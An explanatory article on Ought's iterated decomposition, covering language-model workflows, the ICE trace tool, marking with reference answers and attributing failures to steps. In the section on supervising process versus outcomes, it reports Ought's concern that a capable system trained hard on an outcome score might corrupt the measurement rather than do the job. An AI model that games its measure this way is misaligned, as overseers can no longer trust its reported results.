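# Iterated decomposition with human-refined language model workflows

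## What iterated decomposition is and why Ought built it

Iterated decomposition is a procedure for building and repairing programs that use a language model to answer questions. A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. A developer writes a program that makes several small requests to the model instead of one large one, runs it on papers with known answers, reads the record of what each part did, repairs the part that failed, and runs the program again. The research lab Ought used the procedure in 2022 on questions about scientific papers, and *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and three applications.

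Ought ran a program on a paper reporting a randomized controlled trial of vitamin C infusions in patients with sepsis and severe respiratory failure. Ought wanted to know whether the trial had used a placebo, an inactive stand-in for the treatment, and if so what it was. In the selection step, the program ranked the paper's paragraphs against the question and kept the top one. In the generation step, it gave that paragraph to a language model and asked for an answer. The program failed to report a placebo.

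The selected paragraph was about secondary outcomes. It compared the vitamin C group with "the placebo group" but didn't describe what the placebo group had received. Elsewhere, the paper stated that these 83 patients got only 5% dextrose in water. A developer who saw only the final answer would know that the program was wrong but not why. The selected paragraph shows that the generation step never received the description, so rewording that step's instructions could not have supplied it. Ought therefore changed the selection step to pass several of the most relevant paragraphs to generation.

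A workflow is a program that uses ordinary code to join several language model calls. It is made up of steps, each with its own inputs and outputs.

### The five stages

Reppert and colleagues divide the procedure as follows.

1. Start with a minimal decomposition, the simplest split of the task into pieces that a language model can do. For the placebo question, that means finding the most relevant section and then writing an answer from it.
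2. Run the workflow on a set of test cases with reference answers, meaning answers that people have accepted as correct. Ought calls them gold standards.
3. Evaluate the results, by hand or with a language model, using a measure such as accuracy.
4. Locate the failure by inspecting what went into each step and what came out. Ought built a tool for this, the Interactive Composition Explorer or ICE. If the placebo answer is wrong, either the workflow found the wrong section, or it found the right one and extracted the wrong answer.
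5. Improve the failing step. The developer can split it further, have the model reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought), or supply it with more text. Sometimes a reworded prompt or a changed model setting is enough. A workflow that gets confused by papers with several experiments might first list the experiments and then ask about the placebo in each.

The developer then returns to stage 2 and repeats the cycle until the workflow performs well or the time or computing budget runs out. The paper sets no numerical threshold for good performance, so in practice the developer decides what is good enough.

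Developers use reference answers in this loop both to score the workflow and to diagnose its failures, since a developer who knows the correct answer can see at which step it was lost. Reppert and colleagues say they "always have access to the correct answer" while they work. Building the workflow requires a sample of papers that someone has already checked, though the finished workflow can run on unchecked papers.

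### Factored cognition

The loop depends on being able to split a hard question into easier ones. Ought calls this idea factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which someone could do without knowing the big picture.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains decomposition with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look up facts and do calculations, but you could not learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a technical question about it. Now suppose you could also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own time but runs so fast that its answer arrives at once. Each copy also has 100 copies of its own, which puts 10,000 workers in the second layer, and so on. Ought set up the project to explore what these workers could and could not work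 out together if none of them ever thought for longer than 15 minutes.

Ought was interested in machine learning from the start. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a scheme for building capable AI systems that still do what people intend. The scheme needs a record of people thinking in small, explicit steps, which factored cognition would supply. A model can learn to imitate these steps, and many copies of the model can then take on larger problems.

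Staff gave a more everyday example in Ought's *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022. The question was "Was this a double-blind study?", meaning one in which neither participants nor researchers knew who got which treatment. It splits into one question about the participants and one about the researchers. The participant question leads to the questions of whether there was a placebo and whether people could tell they were getting it. The next question down is which paragraphs relate to placebos, and the lowest is whether a given paragraph states that there was a placebo. A model can attempt that last question from a single paragraph and return a confidence level with the phrases that support its answer.

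### Supervising process or outcomes

Breaking a task into pieces lets people check the pieces. Ought cared more about this than about accuracy on placebo questions, and explained why in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022).

Outcome supervision means checking or training a system only on its final results, while process supervision does so on its individual reasoning steps, which people must be able to understand. Ought treats the two as ends of a spectrum. For question answering, a developer at the outcome end trains one network to turn questions into answers. At the process end, the developer trains separate networks to write search queries, pull out relevant extracts and condense them, each using human examples of its own task. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, sits in between because it had recognisable steps but learned which searches to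 make from people's ratings of its final answers.

A system can have separate parts without being process-based. The game-playing program MuZero has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game progresses. But training adjusts all three together to maximise the expected reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could follow. By contrast, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because its deployment followed a well-understood plan with well-understood modules, even though nobody had watched a fleet of similar telescopes unfold in space.

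Ought gave two main reasons for preferring process.

One reason is that many important tasks don't produce outcomes in time to train on them. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast soon enough, and much the same is true of policy decisions and theoretical research, whereas data on what keeps people watching videos arrive within minutes. Ought reasoned that if AI developers can only train on outcomes, AI will get good at holding attention and persuading people well before it gets good at long-range planning. Supervising the steps avoids this problem because a person can judge whether a step is sound without waiting for the outcome. Ought's example is someone wondering whether to take iron supplements, who looks for studies, discards those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and trusts the conclusion because of the steps used to reach it.

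The other reason was safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy that does not fully separate things that are good from things that merely seem good. A weak system has few ways to exploit the difference, but for a very capable one trained hard to score well, corrupting the measurement might be easier than doing the job, and Ought thought it eventually would be. A system whose parts are each included because they do an understandable job has no overall outcome score to game. Ought did not expect end-to-end training, in which one final score shapes every part of a system at once, to disappear, but argued that reducing it would help at the margin. One reader of the post replied that scarce human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify outcomes better.

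The approach depends on whether long tasks can be broken into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem to solve. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared training a model with feedback on its reasoning process and with feedback on its outcomes in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*. According to Reppert and colleagues' summary, process feedback made the reasoning steps more correct and easier to interpret, but it needed more human labelling.

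Iterated decomposition is a modest form of process supervision, because the developer inspects steps to fix the program and need not train the model. The case studies also differ from the tasks that motivated the argument for process supervision, since questions about placebos have checkable answers and thirty-year forecasts do not. The case studies therefore provide evidence about whether workflows made of visible steps can compete on accuracy, but do not test whether such workflows are safer.

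### Why Ought expected to lose

Ought was worried about accuracy. Its April 2022 post describes the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training then replaced. Someone with a sensible decomposition and one overall score can nearly always raise the score by adjusting all the parts together, but after enough adjustment the parts no longer mean anything on their own. Ought also thought that any entrenched approach would be hard to replace, especially an outcome-based one, so it wanted to push for the alternative early.

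In 2022 process supervision was still ahead of outcome-based training because models were too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. Reppert and colleagues did not expect this lead to last, and wrote that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

Part of the trouble was the labour involved in adding a new type of step to Ought's software. Ought had to decide what data the step needed, create reference answers, collect training examples from contractors and then evaluate the results. In *Elicit*, a plan published in April 2022, the lab argued that decomposition could compete only if setting up a new workflow had "near-zero friction". Other researchers were doing little to reduce this labour. Of the 35 works that Reppert and colleagues tabulate in their review of the field, 25 contribute a new way of splitting up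 some task and only six contribute a tool. Ought developed iterated decomposition and ICE to try to fill that gap. The lab hoped that language models would eventually run the loop themselves, writing the decompositions and diagnosing the errors, while people could still in principle follow the process.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a non-profit that described its mission as "to automate and scale open-ended reasoning". According to its *Most important takeaways* (2022), it had eight staff in April of that year, spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin, New York and Oristà. It received grants from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and other donors who worried about the long-term effects of AI.

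Ought's earlier experiments used people in place of models. Ought (2020) reports the last of them, in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. With settings that Ought fitted afterwards to avoid accepting false claims, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Other settings gave quite different results because judges disagreed so much about single steps. Staff later explained in the AMA that when such an experiment failed, they could not tell whether factored cognition was at fault or they had picked the wrong task, whereas with a product, real users would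 choose the tasks.

That product was Elicit, which began after the human experiments ended in late 2019. Ought announced it as a tool for forecasters and then turned it towards literature reviews, and it later became an independent company. Researchers suited Ought's purposes because they care how a conclusion was reached, and systematic reviewers already work through an explicit series of steps. There was also demand for the literature review feature before it launched, as about 30% of the researchers signing up had said literature review was what they most needed help with.

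As of April 2022, Elicit dropped filler words such as "the" from a user's question and fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 matches from the academic database Semantic Scholar. Two language models, one after the other, ranked these for relevance, and Elicit kept eight. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which Ought had trained further on roughly 2,000 examples, then wrote a short statement of what each of the eight abstracts implied about the question. Other models filled in details such as the number of participants. Ought told users to treat the generated text as around 80–90% accurate and to check it against the paper.

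All of this used abstracts, which often leave out details a careful reviewer needs, such as what the placebo contained or how many people dropped out. So Ought moved on to full texts. The main model in its case studies, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, could handle 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 3,000 words of English. The instructions, the question, the text of the paper and the model's answer all had to fit within that limit. Most papers were too long, so the model could be given only part of the text. Elicit's workflow at the time, which served as the baseline for the case studies, gave the model one paragraph.

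Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their decompositions improved performance mostly by helping the model make better use of long texts, and only sometimes by applying several lines of reasoning to a question. Much of the work therefore went into working around a limit of 2022 models. On test cases that Ought held out during development, the refined workflows raised accuracy over the Elicit baseline from 25% to 65% at describing a trial's placebo, from 53% to 70% at reporting how closely participants followed their assigned treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about natural language processing papers.

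## Setting up the question, the reference answers and the first workflow

Before the loop can start, a developer needs a question precise enough that its answers can be marked, papers with reference answers, a rule for marking, and a first workflow to run. Ought began with the placebo task partly because it was fairly easy. The lab wanted to try decomposition where it would probably succeed and see what still went wrong.

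### The question and the unit

The placebo task has two parts, classifying whether a trial used a placebo and describing what the placebo was. Reppert and colleagues defined a placebo as something given to the control group that mimics the treatment but lacks its active ingredient, and is meant to keep participants from knowing which group they are in.

With this definition, we can correctly classify papers that a search for the word "placebo" would get wrong. In one of Ought's example papers, the control patients waited eight months for a place in a peer support group. The word "placebo" appears in the paper only where the researchers concede that they had no placebo condition. A waiting list doesn't mimic the treatment, and the people on it know they are waiting, so the reference answer is that there was no placebo. Open-label trials, in which everyone knows who is getting which treatment,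 don't count as using a placebo either. Some researchers use the term "open label", while others only describe a procedure without a placebo. One study surveyed both groups and offered computer training to one of them.

Ought used a single label for "no placebo" and "placebo not mentioned", so the marker doesn't have to guess whether a study used a placebo when the paper doesn't say. But a workflow that overlooks a placebo gives the same answer as one that correctly finds there wasn't one, so a developer can't distinguish the two from the label alone.

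Ought counted each trial, rather than each paper, as one case. A trial is one random division of participants into arms (groups that get different treatments) that are compared with each other. Some papers report several trials, only some of which are blinded, so the question "was there a placebo?" has no single answer for those papers. The test set contained 61 trials from 47 papers, although the published classification scores cover only 48 cases.

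Ought scored descriptions only for trials that had a placebo. If the workflow had answered that there was none, its description counted as wrong, so a missed placebo was an error on both parts of the task. Otherwise, the marker checked whether the description was reasonably accurate and complete.

The other case studies used other units. Ought scored adherence (how closely participants followed their assigned treatment) separately for each arm, since people may drop out of one arm and not the other. The test set had 135 arms, and the papers gave adherence information for 56 of them, so a workflow that always answered "not mentioned" would be right 59% of the time. When the task was to list a paper's trials or arms, the marker checked that the answer included every item in the reference answer and nothing else. For natural language processing papers, the unit was a single question, and Ought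 sampled 100 questions from QASPER, a public dataset.

### Writing the reference answers

QASPER came with answers by experts in the field. For the medical papers Ought had to produce its own, in three stages:

1. Two workers hired through Surge, a data-labelling platform, separately wrote what each believed to be the correct answer.
2. A trusted Ought worker reviewed both and wrote the final version. The reviewer could sometimes accept a Surge answer as it stood but more often had to change it substantially.
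3. Ought fixed further errors as it noticed them while evaluating workflows.

Reppert and colleagues report strong agreement between human raters on both placebo questions, so the amount of rewriting is a little surprising. This may be partly because many answers cannot be copied directly from the paper. In a trial of the antiviral drug TDF, the reference answer describes a daily placebo that participants could not tell apart from the treatment. It combines a passage about the trial arms with another reporting that people on the drug were at least as likely to guess they were on placebo. For one short experiment involving alcohol, the reference answer is that adherence was "probably 100%", because the study took two hours and began right after randomisation.

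The third stage carries a risk of bias. A developer is most likely to recheck a reference answer when the workflow disagrees with it, and has no particular reason to check it when both contain the same mistake. Corrections found this way tend to raise the workflow's score. Rechecking a random sample of cases where the workflow and the reference answer agree would reduce this bias.

Still, leaving the errors in would be worse, and errors are common even in established datasets. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading comprehension datasets and had 161 left after removing those with a wrong reference answer.

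The developer also has to decide at this point which cases to hold out for testing. A developer who reads a paper while repairing a workflow in effect adapts the workflow to that paper, so it can't later be used as a fair test.

### Judging meaning or counting words

The creators of QASPER had scored answers with F1, a measure of overlap between the words of an answer and the words of the reference. It combines two fractions. Precision is the share of words in the answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

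F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a complete match. Reppert and colleagues give the example of a question whose reference answer is "yes". If the workflow answers "true", F1 is 0 because the answers share no words, though any reader would mark "true" correct.

A correct longer answer can also get a lower F1 than a wrong answer. Suppose the reference answer for the vitamin C trial is "5% dextrose in water". The answer "infusion of 5% dextrose in water with no vitamin C" is right. It contains all four reference words, so recall is 1, but only four of its ten words are in the reference, so precision is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.57. The wrong answer "5% dextrose in saline" has an F1 of 0.75.

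Ought therefore marked each answer right or wrong according to whether it meant the same as the expert's. It also reported F1 on QASPER for completeness but did not try to raise it. The best workflow scored 69% by meaning and 32% by F1. The four methods Ought tried ranked in the same order on both measures, so Ought would have picked the same one using either. Marking answers only right or wrong does lose some information, since a nearly complete description counts the same as an entirely wrong one.

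### Using a language model as the marker

Judging answers by meaning takes time because someone has to read every one. Language models can now do most of this reading for short factual answers if the developer supplies the reference answer.

Having a reference answer matters more than the size of the marking model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models mark answers to maths problems that a program could also check. They used Scott's pi to measure how well the models agreed with the program. This measure corrects for chance and is 1 when two markers always agree. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. On harder exam questions, recent models with a reference agreed with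 human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues say the method would have looked much less convincing two years earlier, which is roughly when Ought was doing its marking.

Word overlap tracks human judgment much less closely than the best marking model does. Across 1,288 answers that Ho and colleagues also marked by hand, the average correlation with human judgment was 0.85 for the best of three marking models, 0.40 for F1, which measures word overlap, and 0.22 for exact match, which accepts only the reference wording.

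Most of the remaining marking errors are correct answers marked wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied 624 answers and found that a model marking against references alone accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the reference was incomplete. For iterated decomposition, rejecting correct answers is the less harmful error. The developer wastes some time inspecting a workflow that worked correctly, but reading the answer alongside the paper should reveal the marking error. Developers have less reason to check answers marked correct, so they may never notice a wrong one among them.

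A marking model might also rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference answer. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told models to mark strictly by the false ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a marker fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. This could matter for questions about scientific papers, where the correct answer is whatever the researchers did, however unusual. The risk looks small with recent large models, but a developer who uses an older or smaller model to save money should check for it.

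Lists of trials or arms need marking item by item. *ListQA* (2026) covers a similar task, answering factual questions with lists. Its marking model's marks matched human marks on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

On open-ended work, even current models can give very different marks from human markers. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares model marks with those of teaching assistants on student projects, using rubric items worth 100 points in total. On average, GPT-6 Sol marked 48 points lower than the assistants and Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 6 points lower. Yet Opus 5.5's marks correlated best with the assistants' (0.74) and Haiku's worst (0.46), so Opus was better at telling which projects were good, despite its harshness. Such a marker may be good enough for choosing between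 two versions of a workflow, but not for reporting how accurate the workflow is. The models worked from a slightly different rubric and had no report from running the students' code, which may explain some of the gap.

The sensible precaution is to mark a sample by hand and check how often the model's marks match. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist for people who use models as judges. It covers whether they tested the judge for validity and reliability, whether the test set included hard cases, and whether they changed their criteria after tuning the judge.

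### Criteria that shift during marking

People do change their criteria, and often can't avoid it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The standard task was to extract the names of entities from 100 tweets. Two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Others added rules when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

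Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria before they can mark anything, but they find out what their criteria are by marking. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues saw it again in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), where 12 practitioners used a model to score things like CVs and essays. The practitioners worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts advising on an educational chatbot also reconsidered their criteria after comparing its responses with a model judge's ratings.

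These are small observational studies, and their tasks were mostly looser than Ought's. Placebo classification leaves little room for drift because it has a written definition and two possible labels. Deciding whether a description is "reasonably accurate and complete" leaves more, and judging adherence, which Reppert and colleagues call more subjective, leaves more still. If a marker accepts "adherence was good" for the first thirty arms and then decides that an answer should include the figures whenever the paper has them, the marker has to re-mark those thirty arms and the answers from earlier versions of the workflow. Otherwise, a change in the score may reflect the marker's new standard rather than the repair.

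### The Elicit baseline

The first workflow can be crude, since its main purpose is to produce failures the developer can learn from. Ought started from the Elicit workflow that had missed the placebo in the vitamin C trial. In that workflow, the selection step passed a single paragraph to the generation step.

The ranking came from monoT5, a fairly small language model trained to rank passages by how well they match a search query. The generation step gave text-davinci-002 the top paragraph, the paper's title and the question, along with a set of instructions. The model was to:

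- answer in one phrase or sentence, from the excerpt only;
- include everything in the excerpt that bore on the answer;
- make sure that the excerpt supported every claim;
- answer about the paper itself and not about other papers cited in the excerpt;
- reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" if it didn't know.

The last instruction gives the model an alternative to making something up, but it also lets errors go unnoticed. If monoT5 picks an unhelpful paragraph, text-davinci-002 can follow its instructions and correctly report that the excerpt doesn't contain the answer, even though the rest of the paper may. In the placebo task, that reply becomes the label "no placebo or placebo not mentioned".

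### The same idea as a recipe

Ought also published a tutorial on writing such workflows. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, build up a paper question-answering program in Python from a few short functions. In plain words it goes like this:

```
To answer a question about a paper:

    for every paragraph, all at the same time:
        ask: "Does this paragraph answer the question? Yes or No."
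        note the probability the model gives to "Yes"

    sort the paragraphs by that probability
    keep the top three

    ask the question again, with those three paragraphs as background
    return the answer
```

To select paragraphs, the program asks a general language model the same yes-or-no question about each one and uses the probability of "Yes" as a relevance score, so it needs no special ranking model. The calls are independent and can all run in parallel, so a long paper doesn't take much longer than a short one, though it costs more. The last step reuses a question-answering function from an earlier chapter of the tutorial.

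The worked example is a trial that gave an antibiotic to preschool children in sub-Saharan Africa, with the question "What was the study population?" The paper's opening paragraph gets a probability of about 2%, and one later paragraph gets 47%. The paragraph that comes out on top describes how many communities were eligible and how many took part, without mentioning the children's ages. But the final answer is about children aged 1 to 59 months, so the ages presumably came from one of the other two paragraphs. Had the program kept only the top paragraph, as the Elicit baseline did, it would probably have answered with communities. (The printed answer also breaks off in the middle of the children's minimum weight, which is a fault in generation and not in selection.)

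The choice of three paragraphs is arbitrary, since short ones leave part of the prompt unused and long ones may not fit. Stuhlmüller and colleagues suggest, as an exercise for the reader, including as many paragraphs as the prompt can hold. Another exercise is to change the selection step so that the model compares paragraphs in pairs and picks the better one each time.

### Recipes, agents and modes

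Programs like this run in Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (ICE), which also records each run as a trace for the developer to inspect. Its documentation uses one term for the plan and another for whoever carries it out.

A recipe is code that defines how a task is split into steps. An agent, which can be a language model or a person, carries out a single step. Each step has one of a few standard forms, such as completing a text, giving a score or choosing between options. The agent receives only the input for its step, so it has no information about which recipe the step belongs to. Language model agents also retain nothing between steps. A developer can therefore judge a step from its input and output alone.

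The mode determines which kind of agent performs the steps. In machine mode, the default, a language model does every step. In human mode, the prompts appear on the developer's screen, and the developer types the answers. In augmented mode, the developer also answers the prompts, but the model's answer is filled in as a default. The developer can switch modes with one command-line option, without changing the recipe, and can also assign a particular agent to one type of step.

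Ought considers a recipe good if it would produce a good overall answer when a person did each step well in isolation. This standard deliberately leaves out how capable current models are, so a recipe can be sound even if today's model does one of its steps badly. A better model or prompt might then be enough to fix the problem. But if careful people working separately on the steps would still produce a bad answer, the decomposition is wrong and improving the agents won't help.

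The Elicit baseline had both kinds of trouble. In the vitamin C trial, the recipe could have worked if monoT5 had selected the paragraph that described the placebo, as a person doing that step well would have. In the TDF trial, the reference answer draws on two passages about quite different things. If they are in separate paragraphs, even a faithful summary of the best single paragraph would be incomplete. Human mode lets the developer check directly whether the recipe is at fault. The developer does each step by hand, looking only at what that step provides, and if the final answer is still poor, the recipe needs to change.

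## Tracing a run and finding the step that fails

Working through a recipe by hand can expose a bad decomposition, but the developer needs the trace to find out why the model got a particular paper wrong. The trace records what each part of the workflow received and returned during the run.

### What ICE records

ICE records calls to async functions, which are Python functions that can pause to wait for something, such as a reply from a language model, while other functions run. To record a function, the developer adds a one-line marker above it or turns on recording for all the top-level async functions in a file. The trace contains each request to the model and the larger functions that made the requests.

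For each call, ICE stores the output and the inputs, including the prompt and the model's settings. The developer can also have it save intermediate values from a function, such as a paragraph's relevance score. ICE doesn't record ordinary functions separately, so a bug in the code that sorts the paragraphs would appear only as a mismatch between the output of one recorded call and the input of the next.

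A run can contain thousands of calls, too many to read in order. ICE therefore displays the trace in a browser, in three linked views that Reppert and colleagues describe:

- The call tree lists the calls in the order they ran, with each one nested under the call that made it. The developer can expand any branch.
- The table has one row per call, with its saved values. The developer can sort and filter the rows.
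- The detail pane covers a single call and shows its inputs, saved values, output and source code.

A menu lists the recorded functions and how often each one ran. When the developer picks a function, the table shows all the calls to it and the tree highlights them.

Most prompts combine fixed instructions with text that the program inserts for each case, such as the question or a paragraph. ICE's detail pane shows the inserted pieces in alternating colours, and pointing at one brings up the code that produced it. This helps the developer tell whether the fault is in the instructions, which every run shares, or in the inserted text, which usually comes from an earlier step.

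### From a wrong answer to a faulty call

One of the trials in Ought's adherence task involved endometrial resection, an operation on the lining of the womb. According to the reference answer, 52 of the 53 patients due to have the operation had it. The Elicit baseline answered "Not mentioned."

Suppose that the workflow scores each paragraph in a separate call, as the recipe in Ought's tutorial does. A developer could find the fault like this:

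1. Open the tree at the top-level call, whose output is the wrong answer. Below it are the calls for selection and then the call for generation.
2. Click on the generation call and read the coloured part of the prompt. If the selected paragraph contains the figure of 52 out of 53, generation overlooked it and the search is over. Here it doesn't, so generation correctly reported that its excerpt lacked the answer.
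3. Pick the scoring function from the menu. The table now has one row for each paragraph, and the developer can look for the one with the figure.
4. If no row contains that paragraph, the program lost it before scoring, perhaps while splitting the paper into paragraphs. If the paragraph came second, the ranking was nearly right and the fault lies in keeping only one. If it came fortieth, the ranking itself is poor.
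5. Compare the paragraph with the one that came top, to see what the ranking model preferred.

In the last step, Ought often found that monoT5, the ranking model, had picked a paragraph that discussed adherence in a different arm of the trial.

The trace contains no reasons for monoT5's scores, so the developer has to infer them from comparisons like this. When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the trace includes it, but Reppert and colleagues caution that nobody can verify that the reasoning led to the answer. The link between steps is more certain. The generation call received only the title and the selected paragraph from the paper, so its answer could not have drawn on the rest of the text.

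Reppert and colleagues don't report measurements of whether ICE makes people faster or more accurate at finding faults. Measuring this would require traces with faults in known places. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to make them. The researchers put a single error into otherwise correct model reasoning, checked each case by hand, and asked participants to find the error and say what kind it was. They made 42 such cases across six ways of laying out the reasoning. The same design would work for comparing ICE with a plain log.

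### Sorting the adherence errors

A trace explains only one error, so the developer also needs to know which faults are common to decide what to repair first. The baseline got 64 of 135 arms wrong on the adherence task (53% accuracy), and Ought categorized these errors. Ought later did the same for its best workflow, which selected several paragraphs and put experts' worked examples in the prompt.

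| Kind of error | Example | Baseline | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | "Not mentioned", when 52 of 53 patients had the operation | 51 | 18 |
| False positive | How many children entered the study and for how long, when the paper had nothing on adherence | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | A statement that the subjects kept to the treatment, when one man had dropped out over compliance | 4 | 0 |
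| Missing information | "Good compliance", without the average daily intake | 3 | 0 |
| Irrelevant information | Three dropouts and their reasons, when only one had to do with compliance | 1 | 6 |
| Answer to a different question | Participants were sober at the start and watched a documentary | 0 | 4 |
| Total as reported | | 64 | 40 |

The baseline column actually adds up to 65. Ought may have counted one answer under two headings.

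Only 56 arms had any adherence information to find, and the baseline's 51 false negatives mean it missed that information for 91% of them. At most 5 of its 71 correct answers can have been about those arms. The rest were correct reports that the paper had no adherence information, so the baseline could reach 53% accuracy while finding almost none of the information that was there.

Ought traced all 51 false negatives to the selection step, because the paragraph it passed to the generation step never contained the answer. Fixing selection might not correct all of these errors, since the generation step could still give a wrong answer when it has the right paragraph. To measure how much a fix would help, Ought ran a test called oracle selection, which Ought set up by supplying the correct paragraphs by hand and leaving the rest of the workflow unchanged, and accuracy rose to 77%.

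So better selection could gain at most about 24 points with that generation step. The other 23 points came from generation errors that occurred even with the right paragraphs as input.

Converting the percentages back into answers gives a fuller picture. If selection had been the only problem in the 51 cases, oracle selection would have raised the number of correct answers from 71 to 122, or 90%. It raised the number to about 104, a gain of 33, so roughly 18 of the 51 would have stayed wrong. A perfect generation step combined with the old selection step could have repaired only the 13 errors that weren't false negatives, for an accuracy of 62%. The 64 errors therefore divide into about 33 that better selection alone could repair, up to 13 that better generation alone could repair, and about 18 that needed both. (This assumes that oracle selection left the correct answers correct and that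 its gains all came from the false negatives. Neither is certain.)

Ought was right to start with selection. The wording of the generation prompt mattered a good deal once the model was given the right paragraphs, but a developer who started by rewording it would have gained 10 points at most and might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

After the repairs, the workflow missed the information for 18 of the 56 arms, down from 51. But false positives doubled from 6 to 12, answers with irrelevant information rose from 1 to 6, and answers to a different question rose from 0 to 4. Much of this is probably because the generation step received more text, which contains more things to mistake for adherence. A developer who checked only for false negatives would have overestimated the improvement. Selection was also still far from perfect, since the repaired workflow reached 70%, 7 points below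 what oracle selection had achieved with the old, weaker generation step.

One weakness of the diagnosis is that Ought seems to have chosen its first repair partly by looking at errors in the test set, since the error counts match the baseline's accuracy on the 135 held-out arms. The choice to work on selection before generation was broad and would probably have been the same on other papers, but a stricter procedure would sort errors from development papers only.

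### When blaming one step misleads

The errors in the roughly 18 answers that needed both repairs are hard to attribute to either step alone. The vitamin C trial was similar. The selection step chose the wrong paragraph, but that paragraph did mention a placebo group, and the generation step still reported no placebo. Both steps failed in this way in 4 of the 14 trials that the baseline misclassified.

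A later step can also make up for an earlier step's mistakes. Ought's generation step worked fairly well even when given irrelevant paragraphs, so a selection step that passed on too many could score badly by itself but do little harm to the final answer. Ought therefore preferred selection methods that erred towards including too much, because leaving out the crucial paragraph made a correct answer impossible.

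Researchers who study failures in more complicated systems have tried to define which step is to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. Call the result τ′. The action at step t is a decisive error if

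Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one gets the blame.

Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everything goes well after the correction. With oracle selection, the real generation step still has to produce the answer. Under the definition, selection is the failing step in all 51 false negatives, yet correcting selection would have repaired only about 33 of them. The definition is good for finding where a run first went wrong, but a developer choosing between repairs needs the oracle test, which estimates how many answers a repair would change.

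Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign blame differently from Zhang and colleagues when a system includes a checking step. Suppose one step invents a fact and a later step, meant to catch such errors, lets it through. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then, while Zhang and colleagues would blame the step that invented the fact. A developer could prevent the failure by repairing either step.

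The step that looks worst in the trace may only be the result of an earlier mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web-browsing system that clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later steps were failed attempts to recover. Someone judging each step separately might pick one of these attempts instead of the wrong click that caused them all.

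Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied automated customer service for airlines and shops. They replayed 596 failed runs to find the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 runs (11%) had such an action. In the rest, the system had stopped or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible.

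Even experts often disagree about which step is faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a system to search the web first, while another might accept it starting with code. Fixed workflows like Ought's should cause less disagreement of this kind, because the developer has already decided what each step is for.

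### How well models find the failing step

Ought hoped that language models would eventually do this diagnosis themselves. Researchers have since tested them on it, mostly using failed runs by agents. These agents are models that choose their own actions and use tools, unlike ICE's agents.

Labelling failed runs by hand takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

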